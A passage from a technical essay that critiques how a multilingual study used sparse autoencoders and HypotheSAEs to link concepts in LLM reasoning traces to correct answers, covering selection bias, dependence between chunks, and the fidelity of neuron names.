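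LASSO does not remove every duplicate either. In the restaurant reviews, Movva and colleagues' final list includes rude or aggressive behavior by staff, criticism of the staff's behavior or attitude, and complaints about rude or unprofessional staff. Each still helped to predict ratings in a single regression on all the concepts. Two neurons' activations can differ enough for LASSO to keep both, even if the neurons get nearly the same name.

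Ki and colleagues chose correlation because it is fast and simple and balances effect size and prevalence fairly well. They had ten languages and four models to screen and wanted to avoid the extra computation that LASSO needs. The balance is a good reason, but speed matters less here because LASSO should be quick on tables with 256 columns and at most a few thousand rows. LASSO can also avoid duplicates, which would have been useful because each list has only 20 places.

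*CorrSteer* applies the same selection rule to a model's internal activations to improve its answers. It picks candidate features whose activations correlate with success, then keeps those that improve performance when amplified. A text-level autoencoder does not allow this second step.

### Inherited labels

Each trace has one correctness label, which the correlation uses for every chunk in the trace. Suppose an AIME trace has 14 chunks, and a single mistake in the ninth leads to a wrong answer. The first eight chunks are sound but still get the label 0. Similarly, a chunk that tries a wrong approach and later abandons it gets the label 1 if the trace is correct.

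Giving every chunk its trace's label weakens the signal from local mistakes much more than the signal from general habits. For example, if half of all traces fail and each has 14 chunks, a neuron that is active only on the chunk with the fatal mistake in each failed trace would be a perfect error detector. But its correlation with the inherited labels would be only −0.19, because the other 13 chunks of each failed trace have the same label and do not activate it. A neuron for hesitant phrasing that is active on half the chunks of failed traces and a fifth of the chunks of correct ones would rank higher, with a correlation of −0.31, even though it doesn't show where the mistake is.

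One remedy is to correlate each neuron's highest activation in a trace with whether the trace's answer is correct. The perfect error detector would then be on for every failed trace and off for every correct one, with a correlation of −1. *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (Carlson, 2025), a statistical framework for economists, similarly counts a concept as present in a text if its feature is active on any token. However, longer traces have more chances to activate any given neuron, so trace length alone could produce a correlation.

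Trace length affects the chunk-level correlation, because a trace with 40 chunks counts ten times as much as one with four. Ki and colleagues let the models write up to 32,768 tokens, or roughly 50 to 60 chunks of English. A model that repeats itself until it reaches this limit may never give an answer, and its trace then adds dozens of similar chunks labeled 0. The average neuron in the AIME data is active on about 78 chunks, so one such trace could account for most of a neuron's activity.

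Long traces are also more likely to be wrong, at least among answers to the same question. Ki and colleagues had a 7-billion-parameter model answer each AIME question 32 times. Picking the answer with the most steps gave 19% accuracy, compared with 24% for a random pick.

In their study of speeches in Congress, Movva and colleagues kept long speeches from having too much influence by cutting them into ten-sentence excerpts and using at most five from each speech. Ki and colleagues do not mention a similar limit. They could also have kept every chunk and weighted it by one divided by the number of chunks in its trace.

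### Dependence between chunks and between answers

The amount of evidence behind a correlation depends on how many independent observations there are. Chunks from one trace are not independent. They have the same label by construction, and they deal with the same problem in the same style, so they tend to activate the same neurons. If each trace has $m$ chunks, the effective number of observations for a neuron with no real relationship to correctness is approximately

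$$N_{\mathrm{eff}} = \frac{N}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

where $\rho$ measures how similar the neuron's activations are within a trace, from 0 for no more similar than chunks from different traces to 1 for identical. For about 2,500 AIME chunks with 14 per trace, a $\rho$ of 0.3 gives about 510 effective observations, and a $\rho$ of 1 gives 180, the number of traces.

Separate answers to one question are not independent either. Ki and colleagues generated three answers per question, all about the same topic and figures, and the model is likely to fail a hard question each time. Suppose a model fails an AIME question in all three attempts, and one neuron is active on all 42 resulting chunks, and only on those, because they are about the same geometric figure. If there are 2,500 chunks in total and half have the label 1, this neuron's correlation with correctness is −0.13. That would be more than six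 standard errors from zero if the chunks were independent, but it reflects only the model's failure on one question.

The accuracies Ki and colleagues list, such as 0.764 and 0.988, correspond to whole numbers of questions out of 250. This suggests that they counted one result per question, either by combining the three answers or by using only one. If the autoencoder also received only one answer per question, it had 250 traces of school problems for each model and language instead of 750. One of the larger models scored 0.988 in English, which means it got three questions wrong. Anything that correlates with its failures there describes little more than those three questions.

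### The best 20 of 256

The selection step would return 20 neurons even if no neuron were related to correctness, because some correlations would be further from zero than others by chance. With $N$ independent observations, the correlation of an unrelated neuron varies around zero with a standard error of about $1/\sqrt{N}$. Among 256 such neurons, the 20th strongest correlation is typically about 1.8 standard errors from zero, and the strongest is about 3. The table converts these figures to correlations under different assumptions about $N$. The $1/\sqrt{N}$ approximation is rough for neurons active on only a few chunks.

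| Independent observations | Standard error | 20th strongest by chance | Strongest by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,500 AIME chunks | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.06 |
| 180 AIME traces | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.22 |
| 60 AIME questions | 0.13 | 0.23 | 0.39 |
| 750 school traces | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.11 |
| 250 school questions | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.19 |

The German repetition concept's correlation of −0.69 is far outside the range of chance on any of these views, but the Swahili answer-format concept's +0.10 is not. If the 250 questions are the real observations, an unrelated neuron would need a correlation slightly stronger than 0.10 to be selected.

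Selection also exaggerates real correlations. Suppose the cutoff is 0.13 and a neuron's true correlation with correctness is 0.10. The neuron is selected only if chance pushes its measured correlation above 0.13, so the measured value is too high whenever the neuron is selected. Its correlation would usually be lower on a new set of traces.

Carlson gives an example of the same problem on a larger scale. If a researcher tests 10,000 concepts at the usual 5% level and 100 of them are truly affected, even a test that catches all 100 will mark about 595 as significant, and 83% of those will be false discoveries. With 256 neurons, ten of them truly related to correctness, about 22 would pass and 55% of those would be false. Carlson's framework tests every feature instead of filtering them by outcome, and it limits the probability of making more than a chosen number of false discoveries.

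A simpler safeguard is to repeat the selection many times with newly shuffled labels each time, which shows how strong the top 20 correlations would be by chance. The shuffling has to keep all the chunks of a question together. Otherwise it destroys the dependence between them and makes the chance correlations too small.

Another safeguard is to select neurons on one group of questions and measure their correlations on another, but this is difficult with so few questions. Ki and colleagues used the full sets of 250 and 60 questions both to study their hand-designed features and to test whether those features help to pick better answers, because smaller sets might not have shown significant effects. They also do not describe a split for selecting neurons. Dividing the questions into five groups and holding out each in turn would let every question be used for both selection and measurement,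 although the 20 selected neurons could differ between rounds.

### A ridge regression check

The ridge regression that the HypotheSAEs documentation recommends as a preliminary check fits the labels to the embeddings as follows:

$$\min_{\beta}\;\lVert y - E\beta\rVert_2^2 + \alpha\lVert\beta\rVert_2^2$$

Each row of the table $E$ is one embedding, and $\alpha$ sets a penalty on the sum of the squared coefficients. Unlike LASSO, ridge regression shrinks coefficients without removing any. Some penalty is necessary because a LaBSE embedding has 768 numbers and there are only an estimated 750 school traces, so an ordinary regression could fit every training label perfectly without learning anything useful.

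The test is how well the model predicts labels for texts it was not trained on. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. Movva and colleagues consider even a weak signal enough to go ahead.

For reasoning traces, the held-out texts must come from different questions than the training texts. If chunks of one trace, or answers to one question, are in both groups, the model can identify the problem from its topic and predict the label from training. It would then score well even if the embeddings contained no information about the quality of the reasoning. Movva and colleagues similarly kept all excerpts from a speech in Congress in the same group. Even with a split by question, the model may learn which topics are hard, so a good score is necessary but not sufficient to show that the embeddings capture the quality of the reasoning.

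Repeating the test with only the 20 selected neurons shows how much information the selection loses. For the speeches, the full autoencoder had lost almost nothing, but Movva and colleagues found that performance fell when they cut the 4,096 neurons to 20. Twenty concepts were too few to cover the differences between the parties. When they asked for 100 instead, 33 predicted the speaker's party on new speeches. For the restaurant reviews, the 20 selected neurons kept most of the information, and the main loss came afterwards, when a language model described the neurons in words.

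## Naming the selected neurons

A selected neuron is still only a column of activations. To name it, Ki and colleagues show GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, the ten chunks that activate the neuron most strongly and ten random chunks that do not activate it, and ask what distinguishes the two groups.

### From twenty chunks to a name

The table shows extracts from six of the twenty chunks for an invented neuron from the school problems, in English translation.

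| Chunks that activate the neuron | Chunks that do not |
|---|---|
| She pays 10% of "that". Does "that" mean both payments? I'll read the question again. | 252 × 7 = 1,764, and 1,764 ÷ 12 = 147 dozen. |
| "Half as many" as whom? The text mentions Tom first, so probably Tom. | First I'll find the total, then subtract what he spent. |
| It says "per week". Wait, does that include Sunday? | So the answer is 18. Check: 6 × 3 = 18. Correct. |

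"Solves a word problem" would be a poor name because it fits both columns, and "checks a calculation" fits only the right one. "Asks a question" and "questions what a phrase in the problem means" both fit only the left column. GPT-4o would probably choose the second, which is more specific. These chunks aren't enough to tell which of the two names is right, because a neuron that responds to any question mark and one that responds to doubts about wording could both have them as their top chunks.

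Ki and colleagues presumably used the standard HypotheSAEs prompt, in which Movva and colleagues ask for a concrete feature that is absent from the inactive texts and as specific as possible while still covering every active one. For instance, if all the active texts mention golden retrievers or Labradors, the answer should be "mentions retriever dogs" rather than "mentions dogs". The prompt omits the correctness labels, so the model names the neuron without information about whether it is associated with right or wrong answers.

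According to Movva and colleagues' documentation, the software also gives the naming model only the first 256 words of each text by default. A full chunk has 400 words, so GPT-4o may not have received the last third. LaBSE may have encoded even less of the chunk. If both limits applied, a name could describe a passage that had no effect on the neuron.

### Names that are too broad or too narrow

A name is accurate if the texts that fit it are the same texts that activate the neuron. Two numbers measure this:

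$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{texts that fit the name and activate the neuron}}{\text{texts that fit the name}}$$

$$\text{recall} = \frac{\text{texts that fit the name and activate the neuron}}{\text{texts that activate the neuron}}$$

A name that is too broad has low precision, and one that is too narrow has low recall. The F1 score combines the two and is low if either of them is low:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \cdot \text{precision} \cdot \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

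Suppose the invented neuron really responds to doubts about wording, and someone checks three possible names against 100 chunks that activate it and 100 that do not.

| Name | Active chunks that fit | Inactive chunks that fit | Precision | Recall | F1 | Precision if 3% of chunks are active |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions what a phrase in the problem means | 80 | 10 | 0.89 | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.20 |
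| Expresses uncertainty (too broad) | 95 | 60 | 0.61 | 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.05 |
| Asks what a percentage refers to (too narrow) | 25 | 1 | 0.96 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.44 |

The figures in the last column are worse because the test uses equal numbers of active and inactive chunks, while the average neuron in the multilingual study is active on only about 3% of chunks. Inactive chunks are so common in the full collection that the 10% of them that fit the best name outnumber the active ones. A good F1 score on a balanced sample therefore doesn't mean that most texts fitting the name activate the neuron. This matters because Movva and colleagues prove that a name's separation score must be close to its neuron's only if precision and recall are both high.

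### The F1 test in HypotheSAEs

For their published results, Movva and colleagues chose examples differently from Ki and colleagues. They used only texts that activate the neuron, usually ten sampled from the top tenth of activations and ten from the bottom tenth. The weakly activating texts are often near misses, so they help show where the concept ends.

GPT-4o then generated three candidate names for each neuron, using a new sample of texts each time. For each name, GPT-4o-mini labeled 100 strongly activating and 100 weakly activating texts as fitting the name or not. Movva and colleagues kept the candidate with the highest F1 score. They instructed GPT-4o-mini to answer "no" when uncertain, which probably lowers recall somewhat.

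To find out whether fidelity matters, they generated ten names for each of 20 neurons that predicted restaurant ratings, then compared the names with the highest and lowest F1 scores for each neuron. The median F1 was 0.79 for the best names and 0.53 for the worst. On 10,000 new reviews, the best names together explained 76% of the variation in ratings, while the worst explained 61%. The best name was more predictive than the worst for 17 of the 20 neurons. For one neuron, the best name, about disputes over bills or refunds, explained 10% of the variation by itself, while the worst, about the restaurant's attempts to respond to a complaint, explained almost none.

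Compared with writing three candidate names, writing one lowered F1 by 0.04 on average, and writing five raised it by only 0.01. The test also makes little difference on some datasets. For the speeches in Congress, 14 of 20 concepts were significant when Movva and colleagues used the first name they got, and 15 were when they chose among three. But an unchecked name can be badly wrong, like the one about complaints.

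### Why the top ten can mislead

The texts that activate a neuron most strongly often share features that aren't needed to activate it. In Movva and colleagues' example, a neuron is active on articles about European leaders, but its strongest examples are all about Napoleon, so the naming model labels it "articles about Napoleon". For smaller datasets, Movva and colleagues therefore sampled from the top fifth or top half of activations. The software uses the ten strongest texts by default for simplicity, but they warn in the documentation that this "can produce overly specific labels".

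Movva and colleagues compared the two ways of choosing examples on 100 neurons. F1 did not differ significantly, but names from the strongest texts tended to have higher precision and lower recall. In July 2024, EleutherAI studied autoencoders trained on GPT-2's activations and found that names based on the strongest examples scored worse than names based on examples from the whole activation range. The results may differ because EleutherAI tested names on texts from every tenth of the range, whereas Movva and colleagues took their positive texts from the top tenth, where a narrow name is most likely to fit.

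Extreme examples may be less of a problem in the multilingual study because it has so little data. For the school problems, ten chunks are almost half of those that activate the average neuron. But with three answers per question, those ten could come from as few as four questions, and on AIME one long, repetitive trace could supply all ten. The neuron's name could then easily reflect the topic of the problems. For example, one of Ki and colleagues' German AIME concepts is about using logarithmic identities, which may describe a type of problem more than a way of reasoning.

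### Fidelity in the multilingual study

Ki and colleagues report no precision, recall or F1 for their neuron names. They list each concept's separation score, p-value and prevalence, none of which measures whether the name fits the neuron. They also compare concepts across models, languages and datasets by how similarly the names are worded, but two names can be similar even if neither fits its neuron.

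People checked some of GPT-4o's work, but in a different part of the study. Three native speakers each of French, Russian and Chinese judged the labels GPT-4o had given to individual reasoning steps, such as "planning" or "self-checking", and the links it had drawn between steps. Their majority verdict agreed with GPT-4o in 88% to 100% of cases, but there were only two traces per language. This suggests that GPT-4o can interpret a single step well in those three languages, but describing what ten long chunks have in common is harder.

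The published prevalences allow a rough check. Since every text that counts towards precision must activate the neuron,

$$\text{precision} \le \frac{\text{share of texts that activate the neuron}}{\text{share of texts that fit the name}}$$

The Thai concept about mixing several languages fits 90% of the texts. If its neuron is active on about 3% of them, as the average neuron is, precision is at most 3.5%. Even at ten times the average activity, it is at most about a third. The name would have high precision only if the neuron were active on nearly every text. Since an average of eight neurons are active per chunk, at most eight of the 256 can be that common. An English concept about self-questioning, which fits 92% of the texts, has the same problem.

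These names are therefore probably much broader than what their neurons detect. The 36-point difference in accuracy for the Thai concept could still be real, because it is the difference between texts that fit the name and texts that don't. But it would be weak evidence of what the neuron detects.

### Simulation, detection and fuzzing

Researchers have developed several other tests of automatically generated names, mostly for autoencoders trained on a language model's internal activations. Each neuron in those autoencoders has an activation for every token, whereas a neuron in a text-level autoencoder has one for every chunk of text.

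In simulation, which Bills and colleagues introduced in 2023, a language model reads the name and predicts the neuron's activation on every token of a text. The score is the correlation between predicted and real activations. EleutherAI points out that overly broad names can score well. Suppose a neuron is active on the word "stop", but only after "don't" or "won't". A model given only the name "the word stop" will predict activity on every "stop" and can still achieve a high correlation. Simulation also takes about 24,000 prompt tokens for five examples, compared with about 800 for the alternatives EleutherAI proposed.

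One of these is detection, in which a model reads the neuron's name and a set of whole passages, then decides which passages activate the neuron. EleutherAI used 50 active passages, five from each tenth of the activation range, and 20 random inactive ones. The F1 test in HypotheSAEs is a form of detection.

Fuzzing marks some tokens in each passage and asks a model to judge, from the neuron's name, whether the marks are correct. EleutherAI marked the tokens that activate the neuron in 50 passages and other tokens in 20. This should expose a name that describes the general topic but not the words that matter. In practice, the scoring model recognized almost none of the wrongly marked passages. The average of the detection and fuzzing scores correlated only moderately with simulation scores (0.61).

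Detection works on chunks of reasoning without changes. Simulation would need a model to predict one activation per chunk, much as O'Neill and colleagues did for scientific abstracts. Fuzzing has no direct equivalent, although researchers could delete one sentence at a time, embed the chunk again and check which deletions lower the activation.

EleutherAI also had a model write new texts from the name alone and checked whether those texts activated the neuron. For a significant fraction of 300 names, the texts did not. This test would suit text-level autoencoders well. For example, a model could write ten short Thai passages that mix languages, and running them through LaBSE and the autoencoder would take seconds.

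### Evidence that good scores can mislead

A name can pass such tests even when the neuron fails to activate on many texts that fit the name. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) studied this in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, using an autoencoder with about a million neurons, trained on the internal activations of Google's Gemma 2 2B. They used no names, so that a poor name could not affect a neuron's score. They gave GPT-4.1-mini 15 passages that activate a given neuron and asked for ten similar ones. The neuron's sensitivity is the share of the new passages that also activate it.

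Of 10,000 neurons, 2,061 were active often enough, and reliably enough on short extracts, to be included. Of these, 1,347 had interpretability scores of at least 0.9, meaning a model could predict their activity well from a description. But 82 of the high-scoring neurons (6%) were active on at most half of the new passages, including 23 that were active on at most a fifth.

The new passages might have been poor imitations, so human annotators took 62 that had failed to activate their neuron and compared them with real examples. The annotators rated 79% of these passages "indistinguishable" from the real ones, versus 83% of passages that did activate their neuron.

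One known cause is that a specialized neuron activates in place of a general one on some inputs. For instance, a neuron for mathematics may be inactive on algebra because another neuron covers algebra. Similarly, a neuron named "double-checks a calculation" might be inactive whenever the calculation involves percentages. The low-sensitivity neurons are a small minority, and average sensitivity was higher in narrower autoencoders, at 0.92 to 0.94 with 65,000 neurons and 0.85 to 0.87 with a million. It may be higher still with 256 neurons, but nobody has measured it for reasoning traces.

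Tian and colleagues also noticed that adding automatic descriptions to the prompt made the new passages less likely to activate the neuron. After reading samples, they thought some of the descriptions were too general.

Good scores also do not show that training the language model produced the pattern. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, discusses work by Heap and colleagues that applied autoencoders to transformers (the usual type of language model) with random weights. In several settings, the automatic scores were similar to those for trained transformers. Random weights still preserve some of the input text's structure, so a neuron can have a recognizable pattern of activity without representing anything the model learned. Random directions in LaBSE's embedding space raise the same concern for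 text-level autoencoders, because an accurate name could describe a grouping with no special importance.

Lamsiyah and colleagues grade the evidence for a neuron's description. They rate it weak if it consists only of selected examples that activate the neuron, and moderate if the description predicts the neuron's activity on texts not used to write it. Stronger evidence comes from testing the description on deliberately difficult counterexamples and showing that it distinguishes the neuron from similar ones. Ma and colleagues, whose work the survey mentions, use counterexamples to revise descriptions as well as test them. On this scale, the evidence for the names in the multilingual study is weak.

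### Names for reasoning text

It is easy to give neurons names that praise or criticize the reasoning in a trace. One of Ki and colleagues' Chinese concepts for AIME is "Uses a series of logical deductions and checks to verify previous calculations", and accuracy is 38 points higher where it is present. The neuron could more easily respond to words such as "therefore", "since" and "let me verify" than to whether a deduction is valid, because validity depends on the mathematics, and LaBSE's embeddings probably preserve little of that. The name may still lead readers to think that logical deductions explain the higher accuracy.

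A researcher could easily separate these possibilities by editing a chunk and embedding it again. One edit would change a number so that the deduction fails but the phrasing stays the same. If the activation hardly changes, the neuron is not responding to the logic. Another edit would keep the calculation but remove the connecting words. If the activation then disappears, "connects steps with words like 'therefore'" is the better name. That name also sounds less like an explanation of success, so readers would be more likely to ask why the phrasing correlates with correct answers.

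English names can also hide the original wording. For example, one Spanish concept for AIME is about frequent use of the phrase "Wait". Ki and colleagues used a language detector to ensure that traces were in the language of the question, so the traces may say "espera", which GPT-4o translated for the name. Or the English word may appear in otherwise Spanish text, which would be a different pattern. An annotating model that took the name literally would detect "Wait" but miss "espera".

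The problem is harder to notice in Telugu or Thai, which few readers of the study can check. GPT-4o has to recognize a pattern across ten long passages in a language with relatively little text online and then describe it in English. If a habit of phrasing has no English equivalent, GPT-4o may name it by its general function, such as "expresses uncertainty". Ki and colleagues limited their human check to French, Russian and Chinese because they could reliably recruit native speakers only for those languages. If GPT-4o were asked to quote the original words beside each English name, a Thai reader would at least have something to check.

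The choice of naming model also affects the results. Ki and colleagues tried Llama 3.3 70B as well as GPT-4o, but Llama ran much more slowly on their hardware and its descriptions were usually less detailed. One description, "engages in multi-step reasoning", would fit almost any trace. Using detection and fuzzing, EleutherAI also found that better models wrote better names. Ki and colleagues judged the names by reading them, which favors detail whether or not it is accurate. An F1 test could have shown whether GPT-4o's extra detail matched the neurons' activations.

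Such a test is cheap. HypotheSAEs now defaults to the newer GPT-5.2 for naming and GPT-5-mini for annotation, and Movva and colleagues put the cost of scoring the names in their example run on restaurant reviews at $0.19. If that covers the default 20 neurons, scoring a list for each combination of the four models, ten languages and two problem sets would cost about $15, or somewhat more because the chunks are longer than the reviews. The shortage of active chunks is a bigger obstacle, because after ten are used to write the name, the average neuron for the school problems has only about 13 left for testing.

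## Scoring concepts and testing them on new text

The last step measures how closely each named concept is related to correct answers. Suppose 50 of 200 traces question the wording of the problem, and 30 of those 50 are correct, compared with 120 of the other 150. Accuracy is 60% where the concept is present and 80% where it is absent. The separation score is therefore −0.20, and the prevalence is 25%. In general,

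$$S(\hat Z)=\mathbb{E}[Y\mid \hat Z=1]-\mathbb{E}[Y\mid \hat Z=0]$$

where $Y$ is the correctness label, $\hat Z$ is 1 if a text fits the concept's name and 0 if it does not, and $\mathbb{E}$ stands for an average.

HypotheSAEs also runs a t-test, which compares the score with the differences that chance alone would produce. For labels of 0 and 1, the test statistic is approximately

$$t=\frac{a_1-a_0}{\sqrt{\dfrac{a_1(1-a_1)}{n_1}+\dfrac{a_0(1-a_0)}{n_0}}}$$

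where $a_1$ is the accuracy on the $n_1$ texts with the concept and $a_0$ is the accuracy on the $n_0$ texts without it. In the example, $t$ is −2.6 and the p-value is about 0.01, so a concept unrelated to correctness would show a difference this large about 1% of the time. The test treats every text as independent, so dependence between chunks or answers usually makes the p-value too small.

### The neuron's score and the name's score

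A neuron also has a separation score, which compares the texts that activate it with those that do not. The two scores differ whenever the name fits the neuron imperfectly. The table shows an invented neuron that is active on 200 of 1,000 texts. Its name has a recall of 0.8 and a precision of 0.9.

| | Texts | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Activates the neuron and fits the name | 160 | 100 |
| Activates the neuron only | 40 | 40 |
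| Fits the name only | 18 | 0 |
| Neither | 782 | 313 |

Accuracy is 70% on the texts that activate the neuron and 39% on the rest, a separation of 0.31. But it is 56% on the texts that fit the neuron's name and 43% on the rest, a separation of only 0.13. The 40 texts that activate the neuron but don't fit the name all have correct answers, and the 18 that fit the name but don't activate the neuron all have wrong ones.

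Movva and colleagues prove a limit on this loss, which they call Proposition 3.1. If $Z$ is 1 when the neuron is active and 0 when it is not, then

$$|S(\hat Z)-S(Z)|\;\le\;\frac{1-\min\{\text{precision},\,\text{recall}\}}{\min\{\Pr[\hat Z=0],\,\Pr[Z=0]\}}$$

Accuracy on the texts that activate the neuron is an average of accuracy on those that fit the name and accuracy on those that do not, weighted by recall. Accuracy on the texts that fit the name is a similar average, weighted by precision. The proof uses the fact that every accuracy lies between 0 and 1, so the two averages differ by at most $\varepsilon = 1-\min\{\text{precision},\text{recall}\}$. Let $p$ be the denominator of the bound, the smaller of the share of texts without the concept and the share that leave the neuron inactive. A similar argument shows that accuracy without the concept and accuracy with the neuron inactive differ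 by at most $\varepsilon(1-p)/p$. Adding the two limits gives $\varepsilon/p$.

In the example, $\varepsilon$ is 0.2. The neuron is inactive on 80% of texts and the concept is absent from 82%, so $p$ is 0.8 and the bound is 0.25. So if a neuron has a separation of 0.31 and a fairly good name, the name's separation is only guaranteed to be at least 0.06.

The loss is usually smaller than the bound, which allows for the worst possible pattern of errors. If the texts that the name misses or wrongly includes were as accurate as other texts with the same neuron activity, the name's separation would be about 0.26. But naming errors may well depend on correctness. For example, a name that mentions careful checking could miss careless checks, which are more often wrong.

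### Small scores and common concepts

The proposition guarantees very little for a neuron with a small score. If a neuron is inactive on 80% of texts and has a separation of 0.10, the name's precision and recall must both exceed about 0.92 to guarantee that the name's separation is above zero. For a neuron with a separation of 0.02, they must exceed 0.98. Few automatically generated names are likely to be that accurate, since the best of ten names for each neuron had a median F1 of only 0.79 in the restaurant reviews.

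The bound has a different problem for common concepts, because its denominator becomes small. The Thai concept about mixing languages has a prevalence of 90%, so the denominator is at most 0.1. Even if precision and recall were both 0.95, the two scores could differ by 0.5. At the 3.5% precision estimated earlier for a neuron of average activity, the bound is nearly 10, which is too large to limit the difference between the scores.

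Movva and colleagues note that the denominator is usually close to 1 because most neurons and concepts are rare. Many properties of news or speeches are rare, but several of Ki and colleagues' concepts appear in most of the texts. The scores of these common concepts have to be measured directly from their names, because the neurons' scores don't predict them.

### Annotating new text from names alone

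HypotheSAEs scores the concept names in a separate validation step. A language model (GPT-4o-mini in Movva and colleagues' work) reads texts held back from training and decides whether each text fits each name. Its answers form a table of zeros and ones, with a row for each text and a column for each concept. This step doesn't use the embeddings or neurons, so a neuron's correlation with the outcome can't raise the score of a name that misdescribes it. Using new texts also removes the exaggeration that comes from choosing the neurons with the strongest correlations.

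The next step is a joint regression, which predicts the outcome from all the concepts at once. For a yes-or-no outcome and 20 concepts, it has the form

$$\Pr(Y=1)=\sigma\Big(\alpha+\sum_{h=1}^{20}\beta_h\hat Z_h\Big)$$

where $\sigma$ converts the sum into a probability. The coefficient $\beta_h$ measures what concept $h$ adds once the other 19 are in the model. Of two concepts that pick out nearly the same texts, often only one adds anything, and sometimes neither has a clearly nonzero coefficient.

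A concept can also matter in the joint regression even when its separation is close to zero. Suppose half the problems involve logarithms and are harder than the rest. On the harder problems, accuracy is 60% when the model checks its work and 50% when it does not. On the easier ones, it is 95% and 85%. If the model checks its work on 65% of the harder problems and 35% of the easier ones, overall accuracy is about 72% with checking and 73% without. Checking has almost no separation, although accuracy is ten points higher with it on both kinds of problem. A regression that includes "uses logarithms" would show this difference. In the speeches to Congress, the concept "discusses economic growth or growth rates" had a separation of just 0.01 but was still significant in the joint regression.

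If 20 concepts are all unrelated to the outcome, testing each at the usual 5% level gives a 64% chance of at least one false positive, assuming the tests are independent. The Bonferroni correction divides the level by the number of tests, giving a threshold of 0.05 / 20 = 0.0025 and reducing that chance to about 5%. The current software starts from a less strict level of 0.1 by default.

The held-out texts must also not repeat content from the training texts. Upworthy, the website that supplied the headlines, sometimes used the same headline in several experiments, so Movva and colleagues made sure that no headline appeared in both the training and held-out sets. For the speeches, they tested only one excerpt from each so that long speeches would not count several times. For reasoning traces, one could similarly hold out whole questions and either test one chunk per question or use a test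 that accounts for the dependence between chunks.

Validating concepts costs more than finding them. According to the documentation by Movva and colleagues, finding 20 concepts in 20,000 restaurant reviews costs about $0.40. Checking them on 2,000 new reviews requires 40,000 annotations, which take ten minutes and cost $3.50. At that price, annotating an estimated 750 school traces and 2,500 AIME chunks for each pairing of the multilingual study's four models and ten languages would cost about $230, and somewhat more because the chunks are longer than reviews.

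### Results on known topics and real outcomes

Movva and colleagues first tested HypotheSAEs on problems with known answers. They used the Wikipedia articles and bills, labeled by whether each text belonged to one of the most common topics. The method received the texts and labels, but not the topics, and had to produce one concept per topic. The researchers then paired each concept with a real topic and used an F1 score to measure how well the concept picked out texts on that topic.

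The average F1 was 0.58 for the five Wikipedia topics, 0.47 for the 15 topics and 0.67 for the bills. Scores varied a lot between topics, even when the concept had the right subject. A concept about episodes of The Simpsons scored 0.92. One about New York State highways scored 0.71 because the real topic covered roads throughout the northeastern United States. The concept "is about a historical battle" scored 0.36 because the real topic included only battles and other conflicts from 1800 onward.

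"Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation" compares HypotheSAEs with three other methods. BERTopic groups texts whose embeddings are close together and has a language model name each group. NLParam trains a small network to predict the outcome, names its units and repeatedly revises the names. HypoGeniC shows a language model labeled examples and asks it to propose explanations. Each method produced 20 concepts for each of the three datasets with real outcomes. The table gives the number of concepts that were significant on held-out texts in the joint regression.

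| Method | F1 on known topics (Wikipedia 5, Wikipedia 15, bills) | Significant concepts (headlines, reviews, speeches) | Total of 60 | Time on speeches | Cost on speeches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HypotheSAEs | 0.58, 0.47, 0.67 | 15, 15, 15 | 45 | 18 minutes | $1.29 |
| BERTopic | 0.48, 0.40, 0.65 | 1, 12, 10 | 23 | 3 minutes | $0.19 |
| NLParam | 0.15, 0.16, 0.32 | 5, 11, 8 | 24 | 15 hours | $69.92 |
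| HypoGeniC | 0.15, 0.12, 0.25 | 3, 12, 5 | 20 | 10 hours | $11.02 |

NLParam and HypoGeniC are expensive because a language model has to annotate the training texts for every candidate concept. To limit the cost, Movva and colleagues gave these two methods at most 20,000 training texts, whereas HypotheSAEs used all 114,000 speech excerpts. HypotheSAEs chooses neurons from their activations, which take little compute to calculate, and uses a language model only for the neurons it selects. Without the F1 check on names, its cost on the speeches falls to $0.15, slightly less than BERTopic's.

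HypotheSAEs had its largest advantage on headlines, where BERTopic found only one significant concept. Headlines for the same article share a topic, so grouping them by topic does little to distinguish them. Answers to the same maths problem also share a topic, which is a reason to expect HypotheSAEs to suit reasoning traces better than BERTopic, although nobody has made that comparison.

HypoGeniC did slightly better in one test, where its concepts explained 78% of the variation in restaurant ratings, compared with 76% for HypotheSAEs. But some of HypoGeniC's concepts almost restated the rating, such as "expresses disappointment with the overall dining experience". The equivalent for reasoning traces would be "arrives at a well-supported answer", which would predict correctness without showing what the model did differently.

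Movva and colleagues also tested whether their concepts added anything to earlier research. Economists had identified 300 short phrases that distinguish Republican from Democratic speeches. Counts of those phrases predicted the speaker's party with an AUC of 0.61, and adding the 33 significant concepts from a larger run of HypotheSAEs raised it to 0.74. Of the 33 concepts, 28 were still significant after controlling for the phrases. Ki and colleagues could run a similar test with the 16 features they designed by hand, such as the number of steps and the share of steps spent on self-checking. They compare their concepts with these features by reading both, which shows where the two sets agree but not whether the concepts add predictive power.

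These results support the method on datasets with thousands of held-out texts: 4,400 pairs of headlines, 10,000 reviews and 12,000 speech excerpts. The multilingual study has far fewer questions. Suppose a researcher held out half of the 250 school questions and counted each as one observation. If accuracy were 80% and a concept appeared in half the texts, its separation would have to be about 0.22 to pass the Bonferroni threshold in a simple comparison. With 30 held-out AIME questions and 50% accuracy, it would have to be about 0.55. Only very strong concepts could pass, so a proper test would need more questions.

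### Pairs of responses and the effect of length

Comparing answers to the same question is another way to get more out of limited data. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025) adapted the method to datasets in which people choose the better of two responses to a prompt. They subtracted one response's embedding from the other's, which removed much of what the responses shared, including the topic, and trained a Batch TopK autoencoder on the differences. Each neuron represents a way the responses differ, such as one using emojis and the other not. They used only 32 neurons, with an average of four active per pair, because larger autoencoders produced more redundant features and hardly improved predictions.

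They also tested the names more strictly than in HypotheSAEs. A language model read up to 300 held-out pairs of responses on which a neuron was active and judged which response in each pair fitted the name better. They kept the name only if these judgments correlated significantly with the neuron's activations after a Bonferroni correction. Passing this test shows that a name has some connection to its neuron, but the connection may be weak, because with 300 pairs a correlation of about 0.2 would pass.

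To estimate a feature's effect, they fit

$$\Pr(y=1)=\sigma(\alpha+\beta_j z_j+\gamma\,\ell_\Delta)$$

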